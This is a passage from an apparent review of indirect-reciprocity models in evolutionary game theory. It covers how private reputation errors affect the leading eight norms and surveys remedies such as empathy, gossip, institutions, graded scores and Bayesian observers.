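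A universal condemner also helps about one time in twenty, for the same reason. But a shunning player's help goes slightly more often to recipients whom others also like, so the player earns slightly more approval. This advantage is roughly proportional to μ², which is 0.0025 at an error rate of 5%, so it matters only if the benefit is very large.

At an error rate of 10%, shunning is stable only if b/c lies between 5.96 and 6.43. Condemners invade below this range and image scorers above it. With 5% errors, condemners invade unless b/c is above about 10.7, so they would invade in the running example. Even in the narrow range of benefits where shunning resists defectors, its players help each other only about as often as observers make mistakes, so they get only a small share of what full cooperation would bring.

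### Some act must get the same verdict from everyone

Under each of the three stable norms, observers judge at least one of the two acts the same way whatever they think of the recipient. Under simple standing, they always approve of helping. Under shunning, they always condemn refusing. Universal condemners condemn both acts. Observers who disagree about the recipient can therefore agree about the donor, so each such act removes old disagreements instead of passing them on.

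The four norms under which reputations end up random are the only ones without this feature. The feature isn't enough by itself, since 12 of the 16 norms have it and only three can be stable. Image scoring has it for both acts but never gives discriminators a reason to refuse anyone. Cooperation also requires observers to agree about helping. If they agree only about refusals, as under shunning, they agree only in condemning people.

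Third-order norms can have this feature for some donors and not for others. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, therefore extended the method to all of the leading eight. Under these norms, an observer's assessment can depend on their existing opinion of the donor, and under L1 and L2 a donor's decision also depends on the donor's opinion of themselves. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki therefore tracked each player's goodness and self-opinion. They calculated the long-run distribution numerically, since most of the eight norms don't allow an exact solution, and then tested each norm against true ALLC and ALLD players.

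The eight norms fall into three groups, according to how observers judge somebody who helps a bad recipient:

| Norms | A good donor helps a bad recipient | A bad donor helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when assessment errors are rare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (simple standing), L4, L7 | good | good or bad | nearly complete | ALLC |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | lower cooperation |
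| L6 (stern judging), L8 | bad | bad | at most half | ALLD |

In the first group, observers who disagree about a recipient still agree that a good donor was right to help. Most donors are good, so most disagreements disappear quickly.

Under L2 and L5, an observer who considers the recipient bad condemns a good donor for helping, so disagreement about the recipient spreads to the donor. The spread stops when a donor whom observers consider bad helps somebody, because they all approve of the help, whatever they think of the recipient. Players therefore recover from disagreements, but more slowly.

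Under L6 and L8, neither kind of help leads observers to agree. ALLD always invades L6, and it invades L8 unless the benefit is at least five to ten times the cost.

### Unconditional helpers who make no mistakes

Under public assessment, L2, L5, L6 and L8 resist ALLC because they condemn people who help bad recipients. Under private assessment, the same strictness causes disagreement about reputations. The more lenient norms avoid this disagreement, but their leniency leaves them vulnerable to ALLC.

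Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated how far. If donors always do what they intend and μ is small, residents under L1, L3, L4 and L7 both give and receive help about 1 − 2μ of the time, so they earn

(1 − 2μ)(b − c).

An ALLC player always helps and gets help about 1 − μ of the time, which yields

(1 − μ)b − c.

Compared with residents, the ALLC player gains μb because others can never condemn it for refusing to help, but loses 2μc by helping everyone. ALLC therefore invades if b > 2c, however rare errors are. ALLD isn't a direct threat, because it receives help only μ to 3μ of the time, depending on the norm.

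These four norms are therefore stable against both unconditional strategies only if b/c is between 1 and 2. For simple standing with 5% errors, the range is about 1.2 to 2.0, far below the b/c of 5 in the running example.

The earlier result that simple standing is stable at b/c = 5 came from a test against a different rival, a universal approver. Such a player misjudges 5% of recipients and refuses to help them, though everyone else usually considers them good. These refusals damage its reputation, and it earns 3.60, just below the residents' 3.61. A true ALLC player ignores reputations, so it never makes this mistake and earns 3.75. Simple standing's stability at higher benefits therefore depends on the assumption that even people who mean to approve of everyone sometimes misjudge others. ALLC can spread if some people help everyone regardless of reputation.

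This again lets defectors invade indirectly. But ALLC spreads far more slowly than it does among image scorers, because its advantage is 0.14 rather than 1.75.

L2 and L5 resist ALLC over a wider range of benefits than the first group because their observers sometimes give a bad reputation to those who help everyone. However, L2 and L5 sustain less cooperation. The tests cover only ALLC and ALLD, and players in the model cannot change how they judge others. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also leave open whether any of the other 248 third-order assessment rules does better.

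### When some observers are more careless than others

All these models give everyone the same error rate. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, asked what happens when some people make more errors than others. They simulated 100 players who all used the same norm from the leading eight, with assessment error rates spread evenly between 0% and 50%. At 50%, a player's opinions are random. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost.

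Under L1 to L5, careless observers think worse of others than careful ones do. In Le and Baek's approximation for simple standing, a player with error rate σ considers a share (3 − 2σ)/4 of the others good, which is 75% for a perfect observer and 50% for a random one. Under L6 and L7, carelessness does not change this share.

L8 is the only norm under which careless observers think better of others than careful observers do. A careful observer who follows L8 comes to consider most people bad, and mistakes change some of these judgments to good. Careless players therefore help more often. Their own mistakes hardly affect what others think of them, so they help more without receiving more help. Among the leading eight, L8 showed the strongest link between a high error rate and a low payoff. Careless players didn't lose much under simple standing.

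Le and Baek conclude that L8 offers the best protection against assessment errors, because it rewards people who judge carefully. That reward may help explain why a norm like L8 could persist, but it does little to protect cooperation. Careful players do well under L8 largely because they refuse to help most people, much as defectors do.

Le and Baek also varied how often players helped when they meant to refuse or refused when they meant to help. Under six of the eight norms, players who made more of these errors earned less. Under L6 and L8, error rates and earnings were barely related, because observers under L6 judge practically at random and observers under L8 eventually consider everyone bad.

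## Long-run competition with unconditional strategies under private error

The calculations for private reputations described so far compare a rare newcomer's payoff with everyone else's in a very large population. A norm can pass this test and still be rare in the long run, because populations may seldom arrive at it. Hilbe and colleagues therefore let each of the leading eight compete with ALLC and ALLD in a small population with private errors, and calculated how much of the time each strategy prevailed in the long run.

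### Fifty players and three strategies

Everyone starts with a good opinion of everyone else. In each round, a random donor meets a random recipient. Both learn what the donor did, and each of the other 48 players learns of it with probability 0.9. Everyone who learns of it, including the donor, has a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help, and then updates their own opinion of the donor. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two million rounds for each mix of strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1, and averaged payoffs over the second half.

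Players change strategy much more slowly. Occasionally, a player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random and may copy that player's strategy. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earn the same and 73% if the other player earns 1 more. Very rarely, a player instead switches to a random strategy. This mutant strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the whole population plays a single strategy nearly all the time.

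The table gives the share of time the population spent in each strategy, followed by the chance that a single mutant took over. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would take over 2% of the time.

| Norm | Time in the norm | Time in ALLC | Time in ALLD | ALLC replaces the norm | ALLD replaces the norm | The norm replaces ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% | 9.7% | under 0.1% | 4.3% |
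| L2 | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 1.7% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 9.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 12.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | under 0.1% | 40.1% | under 0.1% |
| L7 | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% | 15.2% | under 0.1% | 5.2% |
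| L8 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | under 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Only L2 prevailed most of the time. L8 was played half the time, but its players came to consider everyone bad and never helped. They behaved exactly like ALLD players, so the two strategies replaced each other by chance alone.

### Cycles through unconditional helpers

With L1 or L7, the population cycles as in the error-free models, from discriminators to ALLC to ALLD and back. ALLC spread by drift in those models, but here selection favors it because private errors hurt the reputations of discriminators more than those of ALLC players. A single ALLC mutant takes over an L1 population almost five times as often as a neutral mutant would.

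The takeover probabilities almost completely determine how long each stage lasts. About one ALLC mutant in 10 takes over an L1 population, and about two mutants in three take over an ALLC population. Only one L1 mutant in 23 takes over an ALLD population. The L1, ALLC and ALLD stages therefore last in the ratio 10 to 1.5 to 23, so the population is in the L1 stage about 29% of the time, close to the 30% in the table.

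L2 breaks the cycle at its first step, because ALLC players lose reputation under it and take over only 0.2% of the time. L2 is slightly worse than a neutral mutant at replacing ALLD, but it prevails because populations that reach it rarely leave.

L5 leads to the opposite result, although it resists both rivals at least as well as L2 does. Neither ALLC nor ALLD replaced L5 in a thousand attempts, yet the population played L5 only 0.5% of the time. L5 almost never replaced ALLD, and populations left ALLD even more rarely than they left L5. A strategy's long-run share depends on how easily it can replace others as well as on how well it resists them.

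### Defectors who improve each other's reputations

ALLD is hard to escape under L3, L4, L5 and L6 because observers using these norms approve when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient, so a defector can earn a good reputation by refusing to help another defector. When Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population made up equally of ALLC players, ALLD players and players using one of these norms, the players using the norm had a good opinion of ALLD players 31% of the time under L3 and L4, 42% under L5 and 50% under L6.

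Defectors look even better when they are more common, as a short calculation for simple standing shows. Suppose nearly everyone is an ALLD player, and let g be the share of them whom an observer considers good. If a defector refuses a bad recipient, the observer approves even if they mistake the refusal for help. If a defector refuses a good recipient, the observer approves only after mistaking it for help, which happens 5% of the time. So

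g = 0.05g + (1 − g),

which gives g = 51%. The same reasoning for the other norms gives the last column below.

| Norm | Good opinions of ALLD, equal mixture | Good opinions of ALLD, when nearly everyone is ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8% | 20% |
| L2 | 10% | 19% |
| L3, L4 | 31% | 51% |
| L5 | 42% | 51% |
| L6 | 50% | 50% |
| L7 | 5% | at most 5% |
| L8 | 0% | 0% |

A lone player who uses simple standing among 49 defectors helps about half of them and gets nothing back, so it earns about 0.56 less than they do. When it compares payoffs with a defector, it copies the defector with probability 64%, while a defector copies it with probability 36%. It usually disappears before it finds anyone to cooperate with.

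A lone L7 player helps at most one defector in twenty and earns at most about 0.06 less than the defectors do. Whether one player copies another is then almost random, so chance sometimes produces several L7 players, who can start to help each other. Universal defection is an ESS in both cases. Yet L7 replaces it 5.2% of the time, more than twice as often as a neutral mutant would, because in a small population a strategy can survive a slight early disadvantage and profit later.

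### Recovering from one disagreement

Private errors reduce cooperation even in a population without unconditional players, and the leading eight differ in how well they recover from them. To compare them, Hilbe and colleagues proved what happens after a single disagreement, in which one player considers another bad and all other opinions are good. They assumed that everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. A population recovers if all opinions become good again.

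Under L1 and L3, observers always approve of helping, so when Ben helps on his next turn as donor, Ana changes her mind. In a population of 50, recovery is certain and takes between 49 and 57 rounds on average, or about one turn as donor for each player. Recovery is almost as quick under L4 and L7. It can fail only if everybody else meets Ana and refuses to help her before the disagreement disappears, which is extremely unlikely in a large group.

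Under L2 and L5, Ana also condemns good donors who help Ben. If somebody helps him before he has had a chance to help anyone, she considers both of them bad. Recovery is still certain, because under these norms a bad donor can always regain a good reputation by helping, but in a population of N players it takes time that grows roughly as N log N instead of in proportion to N.

Under L6 and L8, Ana also condemns bad donors who help someone she considers bad, so the number of her disagreements with the others is as likely to rise as to fall. This random walk starts one step from full agreement and N − 1 steps from a complete split, in which Ana considers everyone else bad and they all consider her bad. The population reaches the split with probability 1/N, or 2% with 50 players. Otherwise it takes an average of 175 rounds to recover. On average, one disagreement leads to one further refusal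 under L6 and L8, and to almost none under L1, L3, L4 and L7 in large groups.

Real populations don't get this much time between mistakes. In the main simulations, about 45 players learned of each decision, and on average 2.3 of them misperceived it. New errors arose in almost every round, while even the fastest norms needed about 50 rounds to recover from one. This affects L2 most. In a population of only L2 players who saw every act, players helped each other less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeded 5%.

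### How much cooperation survives

Because L2 players often disagree about each other, a population that mostly plays L2 still doesn't cooperate fully. Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the probability of observing each act, and cooperation under L2 rarely exceeded 65%. L1 and L7 also sustained some cooperation, usually below 70%, and the other five norms sustained essentially none. Cooperation was highest at intermediate benefits, since ALLD invades when the benefit is low and ALLC invades when it is high.

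These results depend on which rival strategies the model includes. Hilbe and colleagues also tested L2 against the twelve strategies that differ from it in a single verdict or a single action. With 5% errors, L2 resists ALLD if b is above about 1.5 and ALLC if b is below about 5. Throughout this range, however, one of the twelve can invade L2. Its players judge as L2 players do, except that they condemn a good donor for refusing to help a bad recipient. L2's 89% therefore comes from a model that left out one of its most dangerous rivals. Similar mutants can invade L1 and L7.

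More frequent mutation allows strategies to coexist. When players switched to a random strategy 1% of the time, mixtures of ALLC with L1, L2 or L7 lasted a long time. Cooperation was highest when this rate was between 1% and 10%, largely because ALLC formed relatively stable mixtures with L1 or L7. ALLD could still invade these mixtures by chance.

Starting conditions mattered only for L7. When all players began with bad opinions of each other, L7 players never cooperated, because under L7 a bad player can become good only by helping a good one, and there were no good players to help.

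### Why simple standing passes one test and fails the other

Simple standing almost disappears in these simulations, although Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that it is an ESS under private assessment. Their explanation, that the two studies measured success differently, accounts for only part of the conflict. At b = 5, the choice of rival strategies matters more.

The most generous rival that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki consider is the universal approver, which sometimes refuses to help people by mistake. The ALLC players in the simulations don't make this mistake, because they consider everyone good whatever they think they saw.

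This difference changes the result even in an infinite population. If everyone sees every act and misperceives 5% of them, simple-standing players earn 3.64 and a lone ALLC player earns 3.77. ALLC therefore invades through selection alone. This agrees with Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's later test against true ALLC players.

The small-population result follows closely from these payoffs. If a mutant always earned δ more than the residents, the copying rule would give it a takeover probability of

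(1 − e^(−δ))/(1 − e^(−Nδ)).

With δ = 0.13 and N = 50, this is 12%. Hilbe and colleagues found 9.8%, which is reasonable because ALLC's advantage shrinks as fewer players pay attention to reputations. In both approaches, ALLC players can invade simple standing at b/c = 5.

At lower benefits, with b between about 1.2 and 2 times c, simple standing resists both ALLC and ALLD in a very large population, but Hilbe and colleagues found little cooperation under simple standing at any benefit they tried. Once defectors take over, they look good half the time to anyone who uses simple standing, so simple standing can hardly ever return.

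The calculation for a large population shows whether a community that already uses a norm can keep it. The long-run share also depends on how easily a norm arises among defectors, and it assumes enough time for many complete takeovers. The large-population calculation is probably more informative for a large community that already cooperates, because a strategy that earns less is extremely unlikely to take over there. The long-run share is more informative for small groups that often collapse and start again.

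### When opinions are independent

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, proved that no cooperative norm is an ESS if people's opinions are statistically independent.

They first consider "solitary observation", where a single random observer judges each act and tells nobody. Suppose Ana is about to meet Ben, and Cleo will judge her. Ana and Cleo have based their opinions of Ben on different acts, so Ana can't infer Cleo's opinion from her own. Ana might gain by helping only people whom Cleo considers good, but she can't tell who they are, so helping Ben improves her reputation by the same amount on average, whatever she thinks of him.

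Let s be the share of recipients that a player helps. Let A be the chance that an observer approves after the player helps, and B the chance after a refusal, both averaged over observers' opinions of the recipient. Among discriminators, the player has a good reputation with probability sA + (1 − s)B and earns

bB + s[b(A − B) − c].

This is a straight line in s, like the one that ruled out image scoring as an ESS. The best reply is again to always help if b(A − B) exceeds c, and to never help if it is below c.

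Under simple standing with 5% assessment errors, 81% of opinions are good. Helping earns a good reputation 95% of the time, and refusing does so 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.95 = 22% of the time. A player who helps with probability s therefore has a payoff of 1.09 + 2.66s. ALLC earns 3.75, the discriminators 3.25 and ALLD 1.09, so ALLC invades the discriminators. Under stern judging, helping and refusing are equally likely to earn a good reputation, so the payoff is 2.5 − s and ALLD invades.

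The only exceptions are norms like generous scoring, for which b(A − B) equals c exactly.

Murase and Hilbe checked the straight-line relation between the help a mutant gives and the help it receives by simulating 100 players with a 2% assessment error rate. They placed one mutant among residents who used simple standing, stern judging, image scoring or shunning. Some mutants helped at random, and others followed rules of their own. In every case, how often the residents helped the mutant depended only on how often the mutant helped them.

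The proof covers all second-order norms, including those under which players act or judge partly at random, and norms with more than two reputation labels. For more complex norms, Murase and Hilbe use a related argument. If residents help 81% of the time, a mutant can ignore reputations and help a random 81% of recipients. Observers can't tell this mutant from a resident, because a resident's refusals also look random to them. The mutant earns the same payoff as the residents however common it becomes, so it can spread by drift. The argument doesn't apply to universal defection, because a mutant who copies its rate of helping is also an ALLD player.

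This doesn't rule out cooperation by a mixture of strategies. Murase and Hilbe cite earlier models in which simple standing and ALLC coexist and keep ALLD out, but they leave open whether such mixtures can resist other strategies. The theorem's premise also doesn't fully hold for a mixture. ALLC players have better reputations than discriminators on average, so two people who have never watched the same act still agree about a recipient somewhat more often than by chance.

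### What shared observation changes

If many people see the same act, Ana's opinion of Ben gives her some information about Cleo's. Murase and Hilbe express this with the probability that Cleo considers Ben good if Ana does, and the probability that Cleo considers him good if Ana considers him bad. The two are equal when opinions are independent. The further apart they are, the more Ana gains by treating good and bad recipients differently.

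Discriminating is Ana's best reply if helping gains her more than it costs when she considers the recipient good, and less than it costs when she considers the recipient bad. Under simple standing, helping improves her reputation only with observers who consider the recipient, Ben, good. With 5% assessment errors, a benefit of b = 5 and a cost of c = 1, the gain from helping is therefore 4.5 times the chance that Cleo, an observer, considers Ben good.

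| How people form opinions | Cleo considers Ben good, if Ana does | Cleo considers Ben good, if Ana does not | Gain from helping a recipient Ana considers good | Gain from helping a recipient Ana considers bad | Discriminators' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reputations | 100% | 0% | 4.50 | 0.00 | 3.80 |
| Private, everyone sees every act | 94% | 54% | 4.23 | 2.45 | 3.61 |
| Private, one observer per act | 81% | 81% | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.25 |

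An ALLC player earns 3.75 in all three cases, because observers approve of helping whatever they think of the recipient. Disagreement lowers only the discriminators' payoff, from slightly above ALLC's to well below it.

In the middle row, Ana gains 2.45 by helping a recipient she considers bad, more than the cost of 1, so she does better by helping everyone. When simple-standing players consider someone bad, more than half of the others typically disagree. If the benefit were only 1.5, Ana would gain 1.27 by helping recipients she considers good and 0.74 by helping those she considers bad, so she would do better by helping only those she considers good. Helping only those recipients is the better choice when b/c is between about 1.2 and 2.0. This is how simple standing avoids the theorem's conclusion, and the limits of the range match those that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found by a different method.

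Murase and Hilbe found that with a 2% error rate and everyone watching, if one simple-standing player considers someone good, a second player agrees about 98% of the time.

Under stern judging, reputations become random even if everyone sees every act, so sharing observations doesn't help and players need some other source of agreement. In the running example, Murase and Hilbe's formula requires that, if one player considers someone good, another agrees at least 61% of the time. That would be enough for stern judging to resist both ALLC and ALLD, but only 56% of opinions would be good, so players would still refuse each other almost half the time.

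Murase and Hilbe also tried norms between simple standing and stern judging, under which observers approve of helping a bad recipient only some of the time. With 2% errors and everyone watching, about 90% of opinions were good when observers approved half the time. Cooperation was also stable over a wider range of benefits than under simple standing, because ALLC players sometimes lost reputation for helping bad recipients. This range narrowed and then disappeared as the share of players who saw each act fell.

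For populations with correlated opinions, Murase and Hilbe tested only mutants who judge by the same rule as the residents but act differently. They suggest that a mutant whose rule produces more agreement might be able to invade. Agreement therefore appears necessary for a stable cooperative norm but may not be sufficient.

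## Ways to keep defectors out despite errors

Private errors can let ALLD in directly or through ALLC, and a remedy that closes one route can leave the other open.

Since Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is an ESS when opinions are independent, an obvious remedy is to make people agree more often. Researchers have also tried giving observers better evidence, letting players forgive, and letting donors punish.

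### Judging from the donor's point of view

Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben because she considers him bad. Cleo, who is watching, considers Ben good, so she condemns the refusal if she judges it by her own opinion of him, but she can excuse it if she judges it by Ana's. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, call judging an action by the actor's opinion empathy, and write E for the probability that an observer does this.

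In their model, each observer judges a donor by a different act, so opinions are independent. In a population of discriminators who use stern judging, with only assessment errors at 5%, their equations for the share g of good opinions simplify to

g = 0.95 − 0.9 × (1 − E) × 2g(1 − g).

The term 2g(1 − g) is the probability that the donor and the observer disagree about the recipient. Each disagreement lowers the chance of approval by 90 percentage points, unless the observer adopts the donor's view. Under simple standing the loss is half as large, because disagreement hurts only donors who refuse to help. The table gives the resulting payoffs for b = 5 and c = 1.

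| E | Stern judging: discriminators | Stern judging: ALLC | Stern judging: ALLD | Simple standing: discriminators | Simple standing: ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 25% | 2.55 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 3.51 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 2.91 | 1.09 | 3.66 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 3.66 | 3.37 | 0.63 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 3.80 | 3.53 | 0.48 | 3.80 | 3.75 |

When observers always take the donor's view (E = 100%), the payoffs are the same as under public reputations. Under stern judging, ALLD can't invade once E exceeds about 12%, and ALLC can't invade at any level of E. Under simple standing, ALLC invades unless E is above about 76%. Below that level, Radzvilavicius and colleagues found a stable mixture of ALLC players and discriminators, with more discriminators as E rises.

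In the simulations of 100 players, average cooperation under the norms that depend on E increased from almost none to almost complete as E rose. Stern judging produced the most cooperation when E was high, and image scoring produced the most when E was close to zero.

They also let E, how often observers take the donor's view, evolve. Under stern judging, an observer who takes the donor's view approves of more people and therefore helps more often. This benefits the observer only if others reward the extra help with approval. When few observers take the donor's view, opinions are almost random, and helping brings no more approval than refusing. When nearly all do, they excuse any refusal that the donor thought justified, so the extra help again brings no added approval. E therefore settles between these extremes, at 73% in the running example according to their formula, provided it starts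 above 27%. If it starts lower, it falls to zero and ALLD takes over.

Under simple standing, E eventually falls to zero, because ALLC players enter the population as E evolves and make E less useful. The remaining mixture of ALLC players and discriminators is close to the point at which ALLD can take over, so chance can easily tip a finite population into defection.

Observers must also know what the donor really thought of the recipient. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, point out that a donor could avoid helping by pretending to think badly of everyone. If all observers believed this pretense, an ALLD player in the running example would have a good reputation 95% of the time and earn 4.75, more than the discriminators' 3.80.

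### Gossip

Gossip can have the same effect as empathy, since Ana's reputation is the same whether Cleo imagines Ana's opinion of Ben or already shares it because they have talked. To keep ALLD out under stern judging, gossip must therefore create as much agreement as empathy does at the 12% threshold, which corresponds to the 61% agreement that Murase and Hilbe's formula requires. Discriminators would then earn only about 2.2, so keeping ALLD out takes much less gossip than restoring full cooperation.

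What people gossip about also matters. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) compares two ways Bob might revise his opinion of John by talking to Alice. He can ask how she treats John, or how John treated her. The second question tells him more about whether John is a defector. Players who asked it were more likely to take over a population than players who asked the first, and they had an advantage over defectors once the benefit of cooperation was above a threshold. The paper adds that real gossip is often about what other people did.

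None of these methods works if people lie. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* notes that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information.

Following other people's opinions can also split a population. According to a University of Zurich summary, *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that giving priority to private information reduced both polarization and invasions by defectors, but also limited cooperation. Populations were stable and cooperative only when people relied on their own experience or on friends' recommendations.

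### A shared judge

People can leave the judging to an institution instead of talking until they agree. In the 2021 model by Radzvilavicius and colleagues, an institution of Q observers publishes one reputation for each player. A strict institution calls a player good only if all its members do, while a tolerant one needs only one member to do so. The usual model of public reputations is the case Q = 1.

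Two strict judges make stern judging more robust. Suppose each judge watches a different act, and both use the recipient's published reputation. A discriminator in the running example must satisfy both judges, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the time.

| | Discriminators | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.80 | 3.53 | 0.48 |
| Two strict judges | 3.61 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

Everyone earns less with two judges, but ALLC and ALLD players lose more than discriminators do.

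Under image scoring and shunning, tolerant institutions work better because they overlook a discriminator's occasional refusal of a bad recipient. In simulations with 50 players and 2% error rates, all four norms could support high cooperation with an institution of the right size and strictness, and two members were usually enough.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues then asked whether people would trust such an institution. They placed one player who followed it among 49 discriminators who judged for themselves. Under stern judging with little empathy, following a strict institution spread much more easily than following a tolerant one, but at first this was because the follower acted much like a defector. While most people judge privately, a strict institution judges almost everyone bad, so its first follower refuses to help almost everyone. The follower still looks good to half the population,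 just as an ALLD player would, and earns more than average. The institution's judgments improve and cooperation rises only as more people follow it.

Once everyone follows an institution, a player who returns to private judgment usually does worse, because they refuse to help people whom everyone else considers good. Trust in the institution spread less easily when ALLD players were common, although under stern judging, trust in a strict institution could spread even then. The model assumes that the institution already exists and reports its members' verdicts honestly.

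### Asking the recipient's neighbors

People without a central institution might still ask someone who knows the recipient. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, placed players on a network in which only a player's neighbors could learn that player's reputation. Before each game, each player asked a random neighbor of the other player. That neighbor had witnessed the other player's latest interaction with probability δ, and could have misunderstood it. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost.

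In one test of invasion by ALLD, everyone began with one of the leading eight norms, and about once in ten time steps a player switched to ALLD. When neighbors witnessed fewer than 30% of interactions, there was almost no cooperation. Between 30% and 40%, L1, L2, L7 and L8 could sustain cooperation, but L3 to L6 could not. Above 40%, all eight norms did well.

L3 to L6 were also the most sensitive to the number of defectors at the start. They began to lose their dominance when ALLD players made up 25% of the population, while the other four norms could recover from a large majority of defectors. This is because defectors can earn good reputations under L3 to L6 by refusing to help each other, which also made ALLD so hard to replace in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations.

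L7 and L8, under which a bad player can recover only by helping someone good, withstood unreliable reports best.

Defectors also spread more slowly when players copied only their neighbors. A successful defector then has few imitators, and once its neighbors recognize it as a defector, it earns less than they do. With local copying, cooperation stayed stable in networks of up to at least 800 players.

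These results mostly concern direct invasion by defectors. Podder and colleagues note that more generous newcomers could be indistinguishable from existing players and persist among them, so defectors may still be able to invade indirectly, through unconditional cooperators (ALLC).

### Scores finer than good and bad

If reputations can only be good or bad, one misperceived act can turn a good reputation bad. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), observers keep a score from −5 to +5 for each player. They add one point for an act that counts as good under the norm and subtract one for an act that counts as bad. They treat anyone with a score of 0 or more as good.

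For example, suppose Ana helps everyone her observers consider good, and each observer misperceives 5% of her acts. Her score then rises 19 times as often as it falls, so it stays near +5. It must drop six points from +5 before an observer considers her bad. Each lower score is 19 times less likely, so in the long run this happens in about one in 47 million observations. An ALLD player who keeps refusing to help good recipients stays near −5 and looks good in about one in 2.5 million.

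Schmid and colleagues repeated the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues with these scores and otherwise the same settings.

| Norm | Time in the norm, two labels | Time in the norm, scores from −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30% | over 80% |
| L2 | 89% | over 80% |
| L7 | 24% | over 80% |
| L8 | 50% | almost 70% |
| L3 to L6 | 0.5% or less | still dominated by ALLD |

Cooperation reached almost 90% under L1, L2 and L7, and stayed above 80% even with a 10% error rate. L3 to L6 still failed, because defectors can improve each other's reputations under these norms even when nobody makes mistakes. Schmid and colleagues conclude that, with private errors, a norm can succeed only if observers condemn a bad player for refusing to cooperate with another bad player.

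Discriminators now misjudge each other so rarely that they earn about the same as ALLC players, as in the error-free models. In the simulations, each could replace the other with a probability of about 2%, as expected from chance alone. For L1, this is a big improvement over using two labels, but defectors can still invade indirectly if ALLC players first replace discriminators by drift.

Adding more scores doesn't always help, because someone at +5 can refuse six good recipients in a row before observers stop considering them good. Cooperation was therefore highest with an intermediate number of scores. Under L2, players cooperated 89% of the time with two scores but only 46% with three.

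### Looking twice

Observers can also keep the two labels but look at more than one act before choosing between them. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) found that one such rule, "look twice, forgive once", is sufficient to sustain cooperation when reputations are private and information is plentiful. Under this rule, observers look at two acts and overlook a bad one if the other is good.

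Judging donors on two acts, and calling them bad only if both look bad, helps most under stern judging, where private errors do the most damage. Suppose half of all opinions are good, and observers judge independently with 5% assessment errors. A single act by a discriminator then looks good half the time, so judging on one act keeps the share of good opinions at 50%. With two acts, both look bad only a quarter of the time, so the share rises to 75%, then to 85%, 92% and finally 99.7%. Observers come to agree without talking to each other because each considers almost everyone good.

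Discriminators then earn 3.99 and an ALLD player only 0.51, so ALLD can no longer invade. Joshua Plotkin, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that the plan also works when people follow different norms. It needs neither gossip nor public institutions.

In this example, an ALLC player earns only about 0.002 less than a discriminator, so ALLC could easily spread by chance in a small population. Mutants that help at random, which Berger and Grüne had to exclude, are also a risk, because a player who helps a random 93% of recipients earns about 0.016 more than a discriminator.

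Observers might also combine reputations with their own experience. *Reputation or personal experience?* describes simulations in which cooperation was more resilient when agents could use both.

### Observers who allow for their own errors

An observer who knows that mistakes happen might not take a refusal to help as proof that the donor is bad. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) models observers who know the error rates and the share of good people in the population. These observers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a donor is good, and assign a good reputation with that probability.

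Suppose that under simple standing, 95% of people are good, observers misperceive 5% of acts, and Cleo sees Ana refuse to help a good recipient. Either Ana is good and Cleo misperceived her, which has probability 0.95 × 0.05, or Ana is bad and Cleo saw her correctly, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95. These are equally likely, so Cleo excuses the refusal half the time. She would excuse it 84% of the time if 99% of people were good, and 17% of the time if 80% were.

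This reasoning is sensible for each observer, but it protects defectors when they are rare. As ALLD players become more common, observers become less trusting and excuse fewer refusals, so defectors stop spreading before they take over. With a benefit three times the cost, Morsky and colleagues found that populations using simple standing could settle on a mixture of many discriminators and a few ALLD players, whether reputations were public or private. Without this reasoning, simple standing with private opinions leads to a mixture of discriminators and ALLC players instead.

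Bayesian reasoning lowered cooperation under most norms, although the loss was often small when errors were rare. Under shunning, all reputations turned bad. Under stern judging with private opinions, the reasoning changed nothing, and ALLD took over as before. The exception was image scoring, where excusing some refusals stopped reputations from collapsing, and all three strategies could coexist if there were enough discriminators at the start.

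Morsky and colleagues also let observers misjudge how many people are good. Under simple standing with private opinions, optimists excused too many refusals, which favored ALLD. Pessimists refused to help people whom others considered good and lost reputation for it, which favored ALLC. Moderate pessimism hardly changed the overall level of cooperation, but extreme bias in either direction ended with ALLD.

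### Forgiving in judgment or in action

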